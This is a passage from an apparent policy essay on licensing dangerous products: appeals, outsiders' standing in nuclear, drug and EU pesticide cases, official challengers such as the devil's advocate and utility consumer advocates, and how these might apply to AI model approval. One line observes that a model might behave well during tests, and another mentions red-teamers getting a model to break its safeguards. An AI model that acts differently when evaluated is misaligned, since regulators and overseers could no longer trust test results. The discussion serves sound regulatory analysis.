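An appeal can also protect against bias without deciding the risk again. A refused company could have the right to argue that officials applied a secret standard, treated a competitor more gently, or ignored its evidence. In the e-cigarette cases, the courts considered such complaints without deciding whether the products were good for public health. This works only if the agency has to publish its criteria and reasons, because a judge can't tell spite from caution when the official has only scored the applicant's "reputation" as low.

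### Making the decision stricter instead

A regulator worried about false approvals can demand more evidence and leave the right of appeal alone, but only if the appeal board becomes stricter too. If the panel refuses every product and the board still approves 5% of the unsafe ones, every company will appeal and 5% of unsafe products will be approved.

The next table shows how many safe products each system must refuse in order to hold false approvals to a chosen level if the panel and the board both change their standards. It assumes that test scores for safe and unsafe products follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one body makes the errors in the earlier example.

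| Unsafe products approved | No appeals | Applicants can appeal | Challengers can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 63% | 50% | 36% |

At the looser target, it hardly matters who can appeal. Either system refuses fewer than half as many safe products as a single decision does, because two independent reviews provide more information than one. This is a real objection to abolishing applicants' appeals on principle. At the stricter target, letting challengers appeal is clearly better. With applicants' appeals, each body must set such a high standard that half of all safe products fail. The objection therefore holds for most ordinary products and is weakest where a regulator can tolerate almost no false approvals.

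A licensing agency could also be stricter about approvals by refusing weak applications quickly but approving none without a full review. Every approval would then get a second look without anyone having to appeal. *Abbreviated Judgments and Asymmetries* observes that a journal may reject a paper without sending it to reviewers but seldom accepts one that way, and analyses when such rules are best. One reason to use them is that the decision-maker cares more about avoiding one kind of error than the other.

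### Sending the case back

Sending a flawed refusal back to the agency is a middle course between giving the applicant a fresh decision and giving them no appeal. American courts usually do this when they find that an agency refused a licence for a bad reason, rather than granting the licence themselves. In *Wages*, the Supreme Court quoted Judge Henry Friendly's advice that courts should generally do so even if the agency may well reach the same result again. If the sweet-flavour companies' victory in the Fifth Circuit had stood, the FDA would have had to reconsider their applications but not to approve them.

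This separates protection against unfairness from the power to approve. Suppose again that there are 1,000 applications, 100 of them unsafe. The court finds a fault in 40% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, and a new panel with the usual error rates then decides those cases. Challengers can also contest approvals before the appeal board, and they choose which approvals to contest as accurately as in the earlier example.

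| System | False approvals | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, no appeals | 5.0 | 180 |
| Court can send refusals back | 5.5 | 122 |
| Challengers can appeal approvals | 2.6 | 187 |
| Both | 2.9 | 130 |

With both kinds of appeal, the system makes fewer errors of each type than a single decision would. The numbers are invented, and the improvement disappears if the court and the challengers can't tell good decisions from bad ones. But the example shows that a legislature doesn't have to choose between reducing false approvals and reducing false denials. *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* similarly argues for correcting both kinds of error, with some preference for freeing the innocent. For a dangerous technology, the preference would be for catching false approvals.

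If a case is returned, a determined agency can refuse again for a different reason, and a small company may run out of money before it gets a fair decision. A deadline for the new decision would help, as would a rule requiring the agency to raise all its objections at once. The law should also prevent the company from using the new hearing merely to get a friendlier panel.

The same remedy has a different effect on approvals. American courts sometimes return a flawed approval to the agency but leave it in force, because cancelling it would be disruptive. The company can then keep selling while officials write a better explanation, which may take years. If any harm from the product can be reversed, this can be sensible, because customers don't lose access over a flaw in the agency's explanation. If the next sale or release could do permanent damage, the court should suspend the approval until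 the agency has decided again.

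## Standing: outsiders who contest an approval

An appeal board or a court can correct a wrongful approval only if someone other than the successful applicant brings the case. That outsider might be a neighbour, a rival firm, a local government or a *public-interest challenger*, a person or group that contests an approval on behalf of people the approval may harm.

Outsiders need two separate rights, one to take part in the agency's proceeding and one to challenge its decision in court. In the proceeding, they can bring evidence, attack the applicant's studies and ask for a refusal or stricter conditions. In court, they can argue that the agency broke the law or ignored its own record. A neighbour who knows that her well lies downhill from a sprayed field mostly needs the right to take part, because judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the evidence the agency had.

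In the last section's example, selective challengers cut false approvals from 5 to 2.6 per 1,000 applications. If standing rules had turned away four in five of those challengers, false approvals would have fallen only to about 4.5 per 1,000.

### How an outsider contests a reactor

American nuclear law gives outsiders an unusually large role, partly because of an early scandal. In 1956, a company applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The government's expert committee warned that nobody had yet shown the reactor would be safe there. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, kept the warning private and approved construction. Labour unions challenged the permit but lost in 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could postpone its final safety finding until the reactor was ready to run. Part of the core melted in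 1966, although nobody outside the plant was hurt.

Congress had reacted in 1957. It gave the expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent place in the law and made its reports public. It also required a public hearing on reactor licences even when nobody objected. That requirement survives for construction permits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975, and an outsider who wants to contest an application now goes through these steps:

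1. The NRC accepts the application for review and announces that people may ask for a hearing.
2. The outsider shows standing. The Atomic Energy Act promises a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected", and the NRC has long read this as requiring the kind of interest a court would recognise. It generally presumes that people living within 50 miles of a proposed power reactor have one.
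3. The outsider submits at least one specific objection, called a *contention*, that meets the NRC's rules. Anyone who gets this far becomes a party to the case, or an *intervener*.
4. A licensing board hears the evidence. It has three members, usually a lawyer and two scientists or engineers.
5. The applicant carries the burden of proof. The intervener has to produce enough evidence to put the issue in dispute, and the company must then persuade the board that the plant meets the legal standard.
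6. The losing side can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the decision, and then go to a federal appeals court.

The rules on contentions are the hardest part. Until 1989, an intervener had to state the basis of an objection with reasonable specificity, but could look for supporting evidence in the company's files after the board admitted the objection. The NRC decided that boards were spending time on speculation, and since 1989 it has required interveners to support each objection with facts or expert opinion and to show a genuine dispute with a particular part of the application. An objection that only calls the evacuation plan inadequate would fail, but one that says the plan assumes cars can clear the coast road in four hours, and cites a traffic engineer's estimate of nine, should get a hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, and the D.C.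 Circuit upheld it in 1990.

This filter is better than one based on who the challenger is, because it tests whether the objection has substance. But outsiders have to pay experts before they know whether anyone will listen. The filter also gives them little help with dangers that only the company's unpublished data would reveal.

Interveners can't normally use a licensing case to challenge the NRC's general rules. If the agency has settled a question for all plants, a board will treat it as closed. Patel (2026) reports in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that a federal appeals court upheld this approach for the environmental side of licence renewals, including the risk of severe accidents. Settling common questions once saves time, but a mistake in the general analysis carries over to every plant.

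### What interveners achieved, and what the delays cost

Interveners have rarely stopped a reactor by winning before a licensing board. They came closest at Byron, a nearly finished plant in Illinois. Local groups, including the Rockford League of Women Voters, had questioned the quality of the contractors' work, and in January 1984 a board refused the operating licence because it lacked confidence in the company's inspections. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence. The company presented results from a large re-inspection programme and had its licence by the end of October. If the plant was sound all along, the refusal was a false denial that lasted less than a year and gave the public much better evidence about the work.

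Delays at two other plants were far more expensive. Shoreham, on Long Island, was supposed to cost about $75 million when its owner announced it in the 1960s, but it ended up costing more than $5 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, and New York's governor backed it. The dispute lasted until 1989, when the owner agreed with the state to close the plant. The NRC still granted a full-power licence that April, after expelling the county and state from the case for defying orders to hand over information, but the plant never sold any power.

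The county's opposition explains why the finished Shoreham plant stood idle, but it explains only part of the plant's cost. The estimated cost had already passed $2 billion by 1983. That year, the crankshaft of one of the plant's emergency diesel generators broke during testing. State regulators later refused to let the owner charge customers for roughly $1.4 billion that they blamed on mismanagement. People who cite Shoreham to show how much public hearings can cost are therefore including money lost to poor management of the construction.

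Seabrook, in New Hampshire, is better evidence on delay because the plant eventually opened. Its first reactor was ready in 1986, but Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, would not submit evacuation plans. The NRC changed its rules so that it could judge a plan written by the utility instead, and interveners fought that plan too. The reactor got its full-power licence in March 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt.

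A reactor of Seabrook's size would have generated about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in those three and a half years. Markandya and Wilkinson, in a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, estimated that oil-fired power in Europe causes about 18 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, mostly through air pollution. If oil had replaced all of Seabrook's output at that rate, the delay would have caused around 450 deaths. The true number depends on what New England burned instead, but *C*, the harm from a false denial, was clearly large. The interveners had reason to question whether the evacuation plan would work, since summer crowds fill the nearby beaches. Seabrook's operation since 1990 doesn't settle that question, because the reactor has had no serious accident that would test the plan.

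A later case at the same plant went much better. Groundwater had caused a chemical reaction that was making Seabrook's concrete expand and crack. A local group, C-10, argued that the owner's method of tracking the damage was inadequate. It won a hearing in 2019, and in 2020 the board accepted the method only with stricter monitoring. The NRC had approved the owner's plan before the hearing, so the reactor kept running and the challenge caused no delay. Hearing a challenge after approval is a good model for harms that develop slowly enough for someone to notice, but it would be dangerous where the first day of operation could do the damage.

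Across all types of case, the NRC granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings in which someone filed one over the past 20 years, according to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Boards still reject most individual contentions. Of the eight large-reactor applications that the NRC approved under its combined construction and operating licence, four went to a full evidentiary hearing. The agency also estimated the average cost of a proceeding in which someone requests a hearing:

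| Participant | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $1.8 million |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | $0.7 million |
| Board members and other decision-making staff | 4,700 | $0.7 million |
| Challengers | 1,950 | $0.6 million |

These figures are rough because the NRC has no data on what applicants and challengers spend. But the total of about $3.8 million is less than a large reactor earns in a week if its electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. Legal fees are therefore a minor objection to hearings compared with any delay to the plant.

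### Only parties can sue

The Supreme Court has made it more important for outsiders to be admitted to the agency's hearing. In 2021 the NRC licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas for 40 years. Texas had sent critical comments on the environmental study but had not asked to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a business with property in the area, had asked to intervene, but the NRC rejected its contentions. Both sued in the Fifth Circuit, which threw out the licence in 2023, holding that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from a reactor.

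In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed this ruling by six votes to three without deciding whether the storage was legal. Justice Kavanaugh explained that the statute on judicial review lets only a "party aggrieved" by a licensing order challenge it. Someone becomes a party by applying for the licence or successfully intervening, but sending comments isn't enough. Fasken could appeal against its exclusion, but had already done so in the D.C. Circuit and lost. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have treated both challengers as parties and ruled the licence unlawful.

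It makes sense to require outsiders to go to the agency first, because the agency has the engineers and can fix a problem before anyone builds anything. Without that rule, a well-funded opponent could say little during the review and save its best argument for a friendly court. But the ruling also gives the agency a lot of control over who can sue it. A challenger whose contention fails can ask a court to decide whether the NRC applied its admission rules properly. If the court finds that it did, there may be nobody left who can challenge the legality of the licence itself.

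### Faster hearings from December 2026

Congress and the President have meanwhile pushed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it 25 months to decide on certain reactors that use an approved design at an existing site, with any hearings finished within 24. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. Hearings under the NRC's rules, last overhauled in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), could not fit these limits because the final stage alone still took nine months or more.

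The new rule took effect on 3 December 2026. It has three tracks, which are described by Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investment newsletter:

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
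| Expedited | Some small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147–162 days |

Boards can extend their decision deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances. Hearings used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. The rule saves time mainly by starting them soon after a board admits a contention. It does not change the tests for standing or for contentions. In the announcement carried by Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient". The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) had called the March draft a meaningful improvement but warned that results would depend on how the NRC carried it out.

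Running the hearing alongside the review is a sensible answer to the objection that challenges cause delay, because a challenge adds no time if both finish together. But interveners must then argue before they have seen the staff's safety evaluation, which was often their best source. To allow for this, the NRC left room in its schedule for a second round of hearings on new information. Under its March draft, though, objections filed after a closing date would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening a finished case.

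The Texas ruling makes the shorter filing periods harsher than they look. A group that needs 50 days to find an expert on a licence renewal has missed its chance before the agency, and probably in court as well. The applicant, by contrast, chooses when to file and may have prepared for years. The time limit should depend on how long a competent outsider needs to read the application, and even a short application can raise a difficult safety question.

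The NRC is narrowing its other checks as well. The hearings that Congress required in 1957 ensured that somebody examined a construction permit even if no outsider could afford to object. They are moving to an informal meeting format, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). A bill in Congress would end the requirement when nobody contests the application, as Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in June. In November the NRC also told the expert committee to concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Each step is defensible for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but together they make an error in a routine-looking application more likely to survive unless an outsider catches it.

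### Doctors against mifepristone

Drug law gives outsiders much less power to contest an approval. They can't demand a hearing on a new drug application, which is largely confidential until approval. They can send the FDA a *citizen petition* asking it to change a decision, and they can try to sue.

The FDA approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000. Groups opposed to abortion filed a petition against the approval in 2002, which the agency did not reject until 2016. The FDA relaxed the conditions for using the drug that year and again in 2021. Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations sued in Texas in 2022. A federal judge suspended the original approval the next spring, but the Supreme Court kept the drug available during the appeals.

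In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors and medical associations had no standing to challenge the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. Under the Constitution, someone who sues in federal court must have a real and personal injury that the defendant's action caused and a ruling could remedy. The doctors neither prescribed nor took mifepristone. They argued that they might have to treat women with complications, which would violate their consciences and divert them from other patients. The Court answered that federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions, and that it was too speculative to claim the looser rules would send these particular doctors extra emergency patients. It also held that the associations could not get standing by spending money to oppose the drug.

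The justices accepted that perhaps nobody could sue over the FDA's decision. They thought some issues belong to Congress, the President and the agencies. For mifepristone, limiting who could sue probably prevented an error. Large studies had found that serious complications were rare, and the lower court's order would have withdrawn a drug that millions of women had used.

The effect of a strict standing rule depends on who bears the risk. A patient who distrusts mifepristone can decline it, and if it injures her, she has a claim of her own. People who live near a reactor or drink from a polluted aquifer can't opt out, so it matters much more whether one of them can challenge the approval in time.

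### Environmental groups and European pesticides

The European Union lets environmental groups contest some decisions without showing a personal injury. To sue over an EU decision addressed to someone else, a person normally has to show "direct and individual concern", and courts have read this so strictly that people usually can't sue over a danger that affects everyone. A 2006 regulation therefore created *internal review*, which lets an environmental group ask the EU body that made a decision to reconsider it, and then challenge the reply in the EU's General Court. The group has to be an independent non-profit that has worked on the environment for at least two years.

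At first this was nearly useless against pesticides. When Mellifera, a German beekeepers' association, asked for a review of the 2016 extension of the weedkiller glyphosate, the European Commission refused to consider it. The courts upheld the refusal because the regulation covered only decisions about individual cases, whereas the approval of a chemical applied to everyone. A United Nations committee had meanwhile found that the EU was violating a treaty on access to justice, and the EU widened the regulation in 2021. Groups now have eight weeks to request a review, and the Commission must answer within 16 weeks, or 22 at most.

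Groups have since had their arguments heard, with mixed results. Pesticide Action Network Europe contested the renewed approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees and fish. The Commission stood by its decision, and in February 2024 the General Court dismissed the group's case. The judges left the Commission wide discretion over technical questions, including whether restrictions on use could control the risk. A challenger has to raise serious doubts about the decision but doesn't have to prove that the chemical is unsafe.

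The groups did better on a legal question. The Commission had repeatedly extended expiring approvals, including chlorpyrifos's, because reviews were running late. Three groups challenged extensions for glyphosate and the fungicides boscalid and dimoxystrobin. Boscalid's approval should have ended in 2018. In November 2025 the General Court ruled for the groups. It held that the Commission could not grant such extensions automatically and had to check whether the applicant had contributed to the delay.

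That ruling matters because extensions had weakened the EU's rule that an approval ends unless someone renews it. But it came too late to affect the glyphosate extension, since the Commission had already renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023. The European procedure is good at correcting how the Commission handles future chemicals but poor at keeping a particular one out of the soil, because asking for a review does not suspend an approval.

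### Rivals with a motive to object

Opponents of broad standing worry that people will use it for purposes other than preventing wrongful approvals. The best evidence comes from petitions against generic drugs. A company whose patent is about to expire can ask the FDA not to approve a cheaper copy, supposedly for safety reasons, and each month of delay may be worth tens of millions of dollars to the company.

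Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied these petitions from 2011 to 2015 in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016). Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA granted 8%. About two in five arrived within six months of the expiration of a patent or other exclusive right. In a 2017 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission accused ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three court cases to protect its antibiotic Vancocin. The courts dismissed the complaint because the alleged conduct had ended years earlier, and did not decide whether it was an abuse.

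A low success rate doesn't show that every losing petition was dishonest, and a rival may know a product's defects better than anyone. The timing is more suspicious, because a real safety problem is no more likely to appear just as a patent runs out than at any other time. Congress responded in 2007 by forbidding the FDA to delay a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. The agency must also answer these petitions by a deadline, which is now 150 days. Under these rules, rivals can still report what they know, but they gain less by filing.

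Lawmakers can also exclude purely commercial objections. The NRC refused to hear Envirocare, a waste company that wanted a competitor held to stricter standards, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1999. American tobacco law, by contrast, lets shops challenge the refusal of an e-cigarette they want to sell. When a risk is irreversible, it seems better to consider a rival's evidence without automatically delaying the approval than to exclude that evidence. An AI company may well be the only outsider with the skill to find a flaw in another company's safety tests.

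### Judges who are not engineers

Outsiders' lawsuits also require judges to decide technical questions they may not understand. The Supreme Court has tried to limit this problem. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it rebuked the D.C. Circuit for sending back a reactor licence because the judges wanted more thorough procedures than the law required. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), it told courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

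This objection is strong against fresh review by ordinary courts but weak against letting outsiders take part before the agency. A board with two technical members can judge a dispute about concrete. Interveners can improve a record that nobody else would have tested, and the court then only has to check whether the agency addressed their evidence. A law that closed the agency's hearing to outsiders and relied on lawsuits would send their technical arguments to the courts, the forum least suited to judging them.

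### Who can show injury from an AI model?

Most people threatened by a catastrophic AI failure would struggle to sue an American agency before it happened, because the injury would be uncertain and widely shared. But courts treat some increases in risk as injuries. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge an exemption for a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the exemption could be expected to give two to four of them the disease.

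Suppose that releasing a model brings a 1% chance of a disaster that kills one person in a thousand. Each person's risk is 1 in 100,000, twice as high as in the ozone case, and the expected number of deaths in a group of half a million is five. In the ozone case, however, some of the group's members were almost sure to get skin cancer, whereas here there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. The same court has since required a substantial probability of harm as well as an increased risk, so the AI challengers would probably lose, even though a regulator with a threshold below 1% should refuse the licence.

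Parties with narrower injuries would have a better chance of establishing standing. A hospital whose software the model can break into could point to a specific threat and to the cost of defending against it. Neighbours of a data centre could complain about exhaust from its generators. Courts might then hear the exhaust case while nobody had standing to raise the larger danger from the model.

Congress can't abolish the constitutional requirement of injury, but it can work around parts of it. Agencies aren't courts, so a statute could let any resident, or any group with relevant expertise, take part in the hearing. It could also require developers to publish certain safety information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they said a statute entitled them to, even though many others lacked it too. Such a lawsuit could force disclosure but would not by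 itself overturn an approval. State legislatures have more freedom, because the federal injury requirement doesn't bind state courts.

If anyone can object, the agency needs a way to deal with thousands of form letters. The 1989 nuclear rule is a reasonable model because it screens out objections that lack evidence. For AI, a challenger might have to identify a step in the developer's safety case and give a test result or expert opinion against it. The agency could combine duplicate objections and hear each issue once.

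### Objecting to evidence nobody can read

That filter fails if the safety case is secret, because an outsider can't show a genuine dispute with a document that only the developer and the agency have seen. Some secrecy would be justified, since a full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen could be dangerous, but some would only protect the developer from embarrassment or competition.

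Under European pesticide law, regulators used to withhold most safety studies as business secrets. In 2019 the General Court ordered the EU's food safety agency to release studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer, ruling that the public's interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since 2021, the law has required the agency to publish the studies behind an application early in its review, so challengers can read them before the decision. Applicants can still keep details confidential if they can justify it.

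The NRC lets potential interveners request sensitive documents if they show that they are likely to have standing and need the information. They may have to sign a promise not to disclose them. This works for a trade secret about fuel, but the request uses up time when the whole filing period may be 30 days. A better rule would start the filing period when the challenger receives the documents. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) notes that the agency has also revised its section on confidential information without asking for public comment, although the change seemed to affect the public interest.

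Outsiders can often test an AI model themselves without reading the developer's files, an option they don't have with reactors. Before approving a model, a regulator could give qualified groups a month of supervised access to it on the developer's computers, with the results going to the agency. A group that made the model break its safeguards would have evidence for a contention. This would not reveal everything, because a model might behave well during tests, and outsiders would learn little about the developer's internal security.

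The agency could hear the most dangerous findings in private and admit only a few experts with security clearances. The public would then have to trust people it can't question. These experts would be scarce, and many would have worked for the companies they were checking or hope to work for them later. If the evidence is too sensitive even for them, only someone inside the government can contest the approval.

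## Officials and funded advocates who argue against approval

An outsider can contest an approval only if she notices the danger, can pay for experts and can see the evidence. A legislature can instead assign an official to argue against approval. When a company applies for a licence to sell a weedkiller, for example, this official reads the groundwater studies, hires a hydrologist, argues for refusal before the licensing panel, and appeals if the panel approves the product.

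Other people do parts of this work. An ordinary agency reviewer has to weigh both sides and recommend whatever the evidence supports. An ombudsman investigates complaints about how officials treated someone. He might ask why the agency never answered the neighbour's letter, but he takes no position on whether the spray is safe. An outside group does take a position, but it picks its own cases, raises its own money and answers to its members or donors.

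The case for an official challenger starts with the fact that a company seeking a licence has more reason to pay for experts than any one person its product might harm. Suppose the licence is worth $100 million to the company, and the weedkiller would do $200 million of damage to the wells of a million people. The company would readily spend $1 million on experts. Each well owner stands to lose only $200, so none of them would pay a hydrologist $50,000 to protect everyone's water. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake.

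The groups that do organise may not speak for those most at risk. Seifter (2019), in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, notes that interest groups dominate public participation in American agencies, and that the law barely accounts for how this affects the value of participation. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial customers dominated the representation of "consumers" before the energy regulator, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

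### The devil's advocate

The best-known official challenger is the Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, or "devil's advocate", who argued against proposed saints. Pope Urban VIII appointed the first permanent one, Antonio Cerri, in 1631, according to Gray's doctoral thesis in Church law, *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith* (2015). A candidate's supporters, led by an agent called the postulator, had to prove that the candidate had died a martyr or lived with heroic virtue.

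Under the Church's 1917 code, the procedure resembled a trial. The promoter wrote the questions for the witnesses, and the postulator was not allowed to see them. The promoter could also call his own witnesses. He filed objections to each of three dossiers, and the candidate's advocate had to answer them. He could intervene at every stage, including the last one before the Pope, but he could not praise the candidate or vote in favour. The Pope made the final decision, so the promoter could not block a candidate.

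In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) kept the promoter's title but changed the job. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess a candidate, and votes with them. A different official, the relator, prepares the dossier with a collaborator proposed by the postulator. The common claim that John Paul II abolished the promoter's office, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *A saint in the family*, is mistaken.

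Gray points out that nobody at the theologians' meeting, or at the later meeting of cardinals and bishops, now has the specific duty to argue against the candidate. If the earlier experts all agreed, the cardinals might read only favourable reports. The local inquiry can still call hostile witnesses, and in Mother Teresa's case it heard the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had published a book attacking her. But a witness only answers questions and can't examine the other witnesses or reply to the candidate's supporters.

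Beatifications, the last step before sainthood, seem to show that an institution approves more candidates when it weakens its official challenger. *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022) reports that beatifications of "confessors", candidates who were not martyrs, rose from 0.7 a year between 1588 and 1977 to 12 a year under John Paul II.

The change in the promoter's job may not explain this rise, because the same reforms also cut the waiting period before a case could begin from 50 years to five and halved the number of miracles required. John Paul II also wanted more saints from more countries, which McCleary and Barro interpret partly as a response to competition from Pentecostal churches. His average includes the five years before the reform. The figures for martyrs are even harder to use because popes beatify them in groups, including 813 people from the Italian town of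 Otranto in 1771.

The figures also don't show that the Church now makes more false approvals. They leave out the candidates who failed, so they don't give an approval rate, and no outside test can show which saints were undeserving. A legislature can learn from the Church's experience how to build the office, but can't use it to estimate how many errors such an office prevents.

### Advocates for electricity customers

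American electricity regulation offers better evidence. In most states a commission decides how much profit a utility may earn and what each class of customer pays. When prices rose steeply in the 1970s, legislatures worried that the commissions had grown too close to the utilities, and many created a public consumer advocate to argue the customers' side. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create one when they were unsure of re-election. An advocate would keep protecting the Democrats' supporters after the party lost power.

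Holburn and Spiller (2002), in *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, studied the effects of these advocates and of elected commissioners. The fullest results are in Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, which collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. By then 33 states had an advocate, typically with 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million. Advocates had the right to see everything the utility filed, bring witnesses, and appeal to the state courts.

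A simple comparison of states with and without advocates could mislead in two ways. States that create advocates may favour customers anyway, so the researchers compared each state before and after it created an advocate. Utilities also choose when to ask for a price rise and may avoid asking when they expect a fight, so the researchers estimated the chance of a review as well as its outcome.

- In any given year, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to face a review if its state had an advocate. The average chance was 28%.
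- When a review did take place, the commission allowed a return on shareholders' equity that was 0.45 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 13.5%. That cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income, and saved a household about $6.
- Commissions also moved costs from households to businesses, which saved the average household another $42 a year. This estimate is much weaker because it depends on only three states that created advocates after 1990.

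An Illinois case shows how an advocate can have this effect. In 2006, the utility ComEd asked for a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%. It had to justify its choice from the evidence, so it could not ignore the expert.

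As a further check, Fremeth and colleagues predicted which states would have an advocate from whether they had an ombudsman, who takes no part in rate cases. The estimated effect on returns grew to 0.83 points. This check offers limited reassurance, because the pro-consumer politics that are thought to lead states to have both ombudsmen and advocates could also influence the commission directly.

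The study is good evidence that an official challenger can change decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions became more accurate. A lower return benefits customers only if the utility can still afford to maintain its network. The large shift from businesses to households also suggests that advocates, whom governors or attorneys general usually appoint, look after voters first. An official challenger for AI or pesticides might similarly concentrate on the risks that worry voters most, even if other risks are worse.

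In the same statistics, elected commissioners are associated with allowed returns about 2.6 points lower than those under appointed commissioners. That estimate depends entirely on states that switched between electing and appointing commissioners, but it suggests that the choice of decision-makers can matter more than who argues before them.

### Paying outsiders to object

A government can also pay outside groups to argue against approval. California's utilities commission has utilities reimburse groups and individuals who make a "substantial contribution" to one of its decisions. The utilities recover the cost from customers. The California State Auditor (2013) reported that the commission awarded $25.5 million for 337 claims from 2008 to 2012, or about $76,000 per claim. It found that the awards generally followed the law, despite administrative weaknesses.

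The largest recipient, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, according to Sforza, a reporter at the *Orange County Register*. That is about 15 cents a year for each Californian. TURN calculates that it saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period, but it has an incentive to claim credit for savings the commission might have ordered anyway.

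The value of a funded advocate's work is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a commission would have done without it. In a recent case, the utility PG&E asked to raise its spending limits for connecting customers to the grid, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed smaller increases, including $456 million for 2025. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* then paid TURN the full $289,380 it had claimed for its part in the case. If TURN's arguments were responsible for even 1% of a $100 million cut, they were worth more than three times the award.

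California runs a separate programme for insurance rates, which has drawn more criticism. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1.43 million in 2025, which PropertyCasualty360 (2026) puts at nearly 97% of the money awarded. Insurers pay these awards and may pass the cost on to policyholders. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to spread the money among more groups. Critics also say the programme rewards delay, because groups can bill more hours on a longer case.

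These are reasonable complaints, though one group may receive most of the money just because few groups have the necessary skill. A cap on paid hours would weaken the motive for delay. The more serious weakness for safety licensing is that a group is paid afterwards, by the agency whose work it criticised, and only if the agency adopted some of its arguments. If an objection costs $100,000 to prepare and has a 20% chance of success, a group that recovers only its costs, and only when it wins, loses $80,000 on average. It will therefore avoid raising unlikely dangers, even those severe enough to justify a refusal.

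Payment can also be slow. State law gives the utilities commission 75 days to decide a claim, yet CPUC's August list, *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), includes claims filed in October 2024. A group of neighbours with one engineer may not be able to wait two years for its money, as a large group can. Canada's nuclear regulator avoids some of these problems by awarding grants to participants in advance. Since the early 1990s, Congress has barred the NRC from paying interveners.

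### Aducanumab: dissent without an appeal

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab over the objections of well-informed opponents who had no power beyond stating their opinion. Biogen developed the drug to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials of identical design because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. After examining more data, it announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose in that trial declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

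The FDA asked its outside advisers about the drug in November 2020. Its neurology office had written a largely favourable briefing document jointly with Biogen. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, disagreed and wrote that the trials did not provide substantial evidence of a benefit. The advisers voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
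| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
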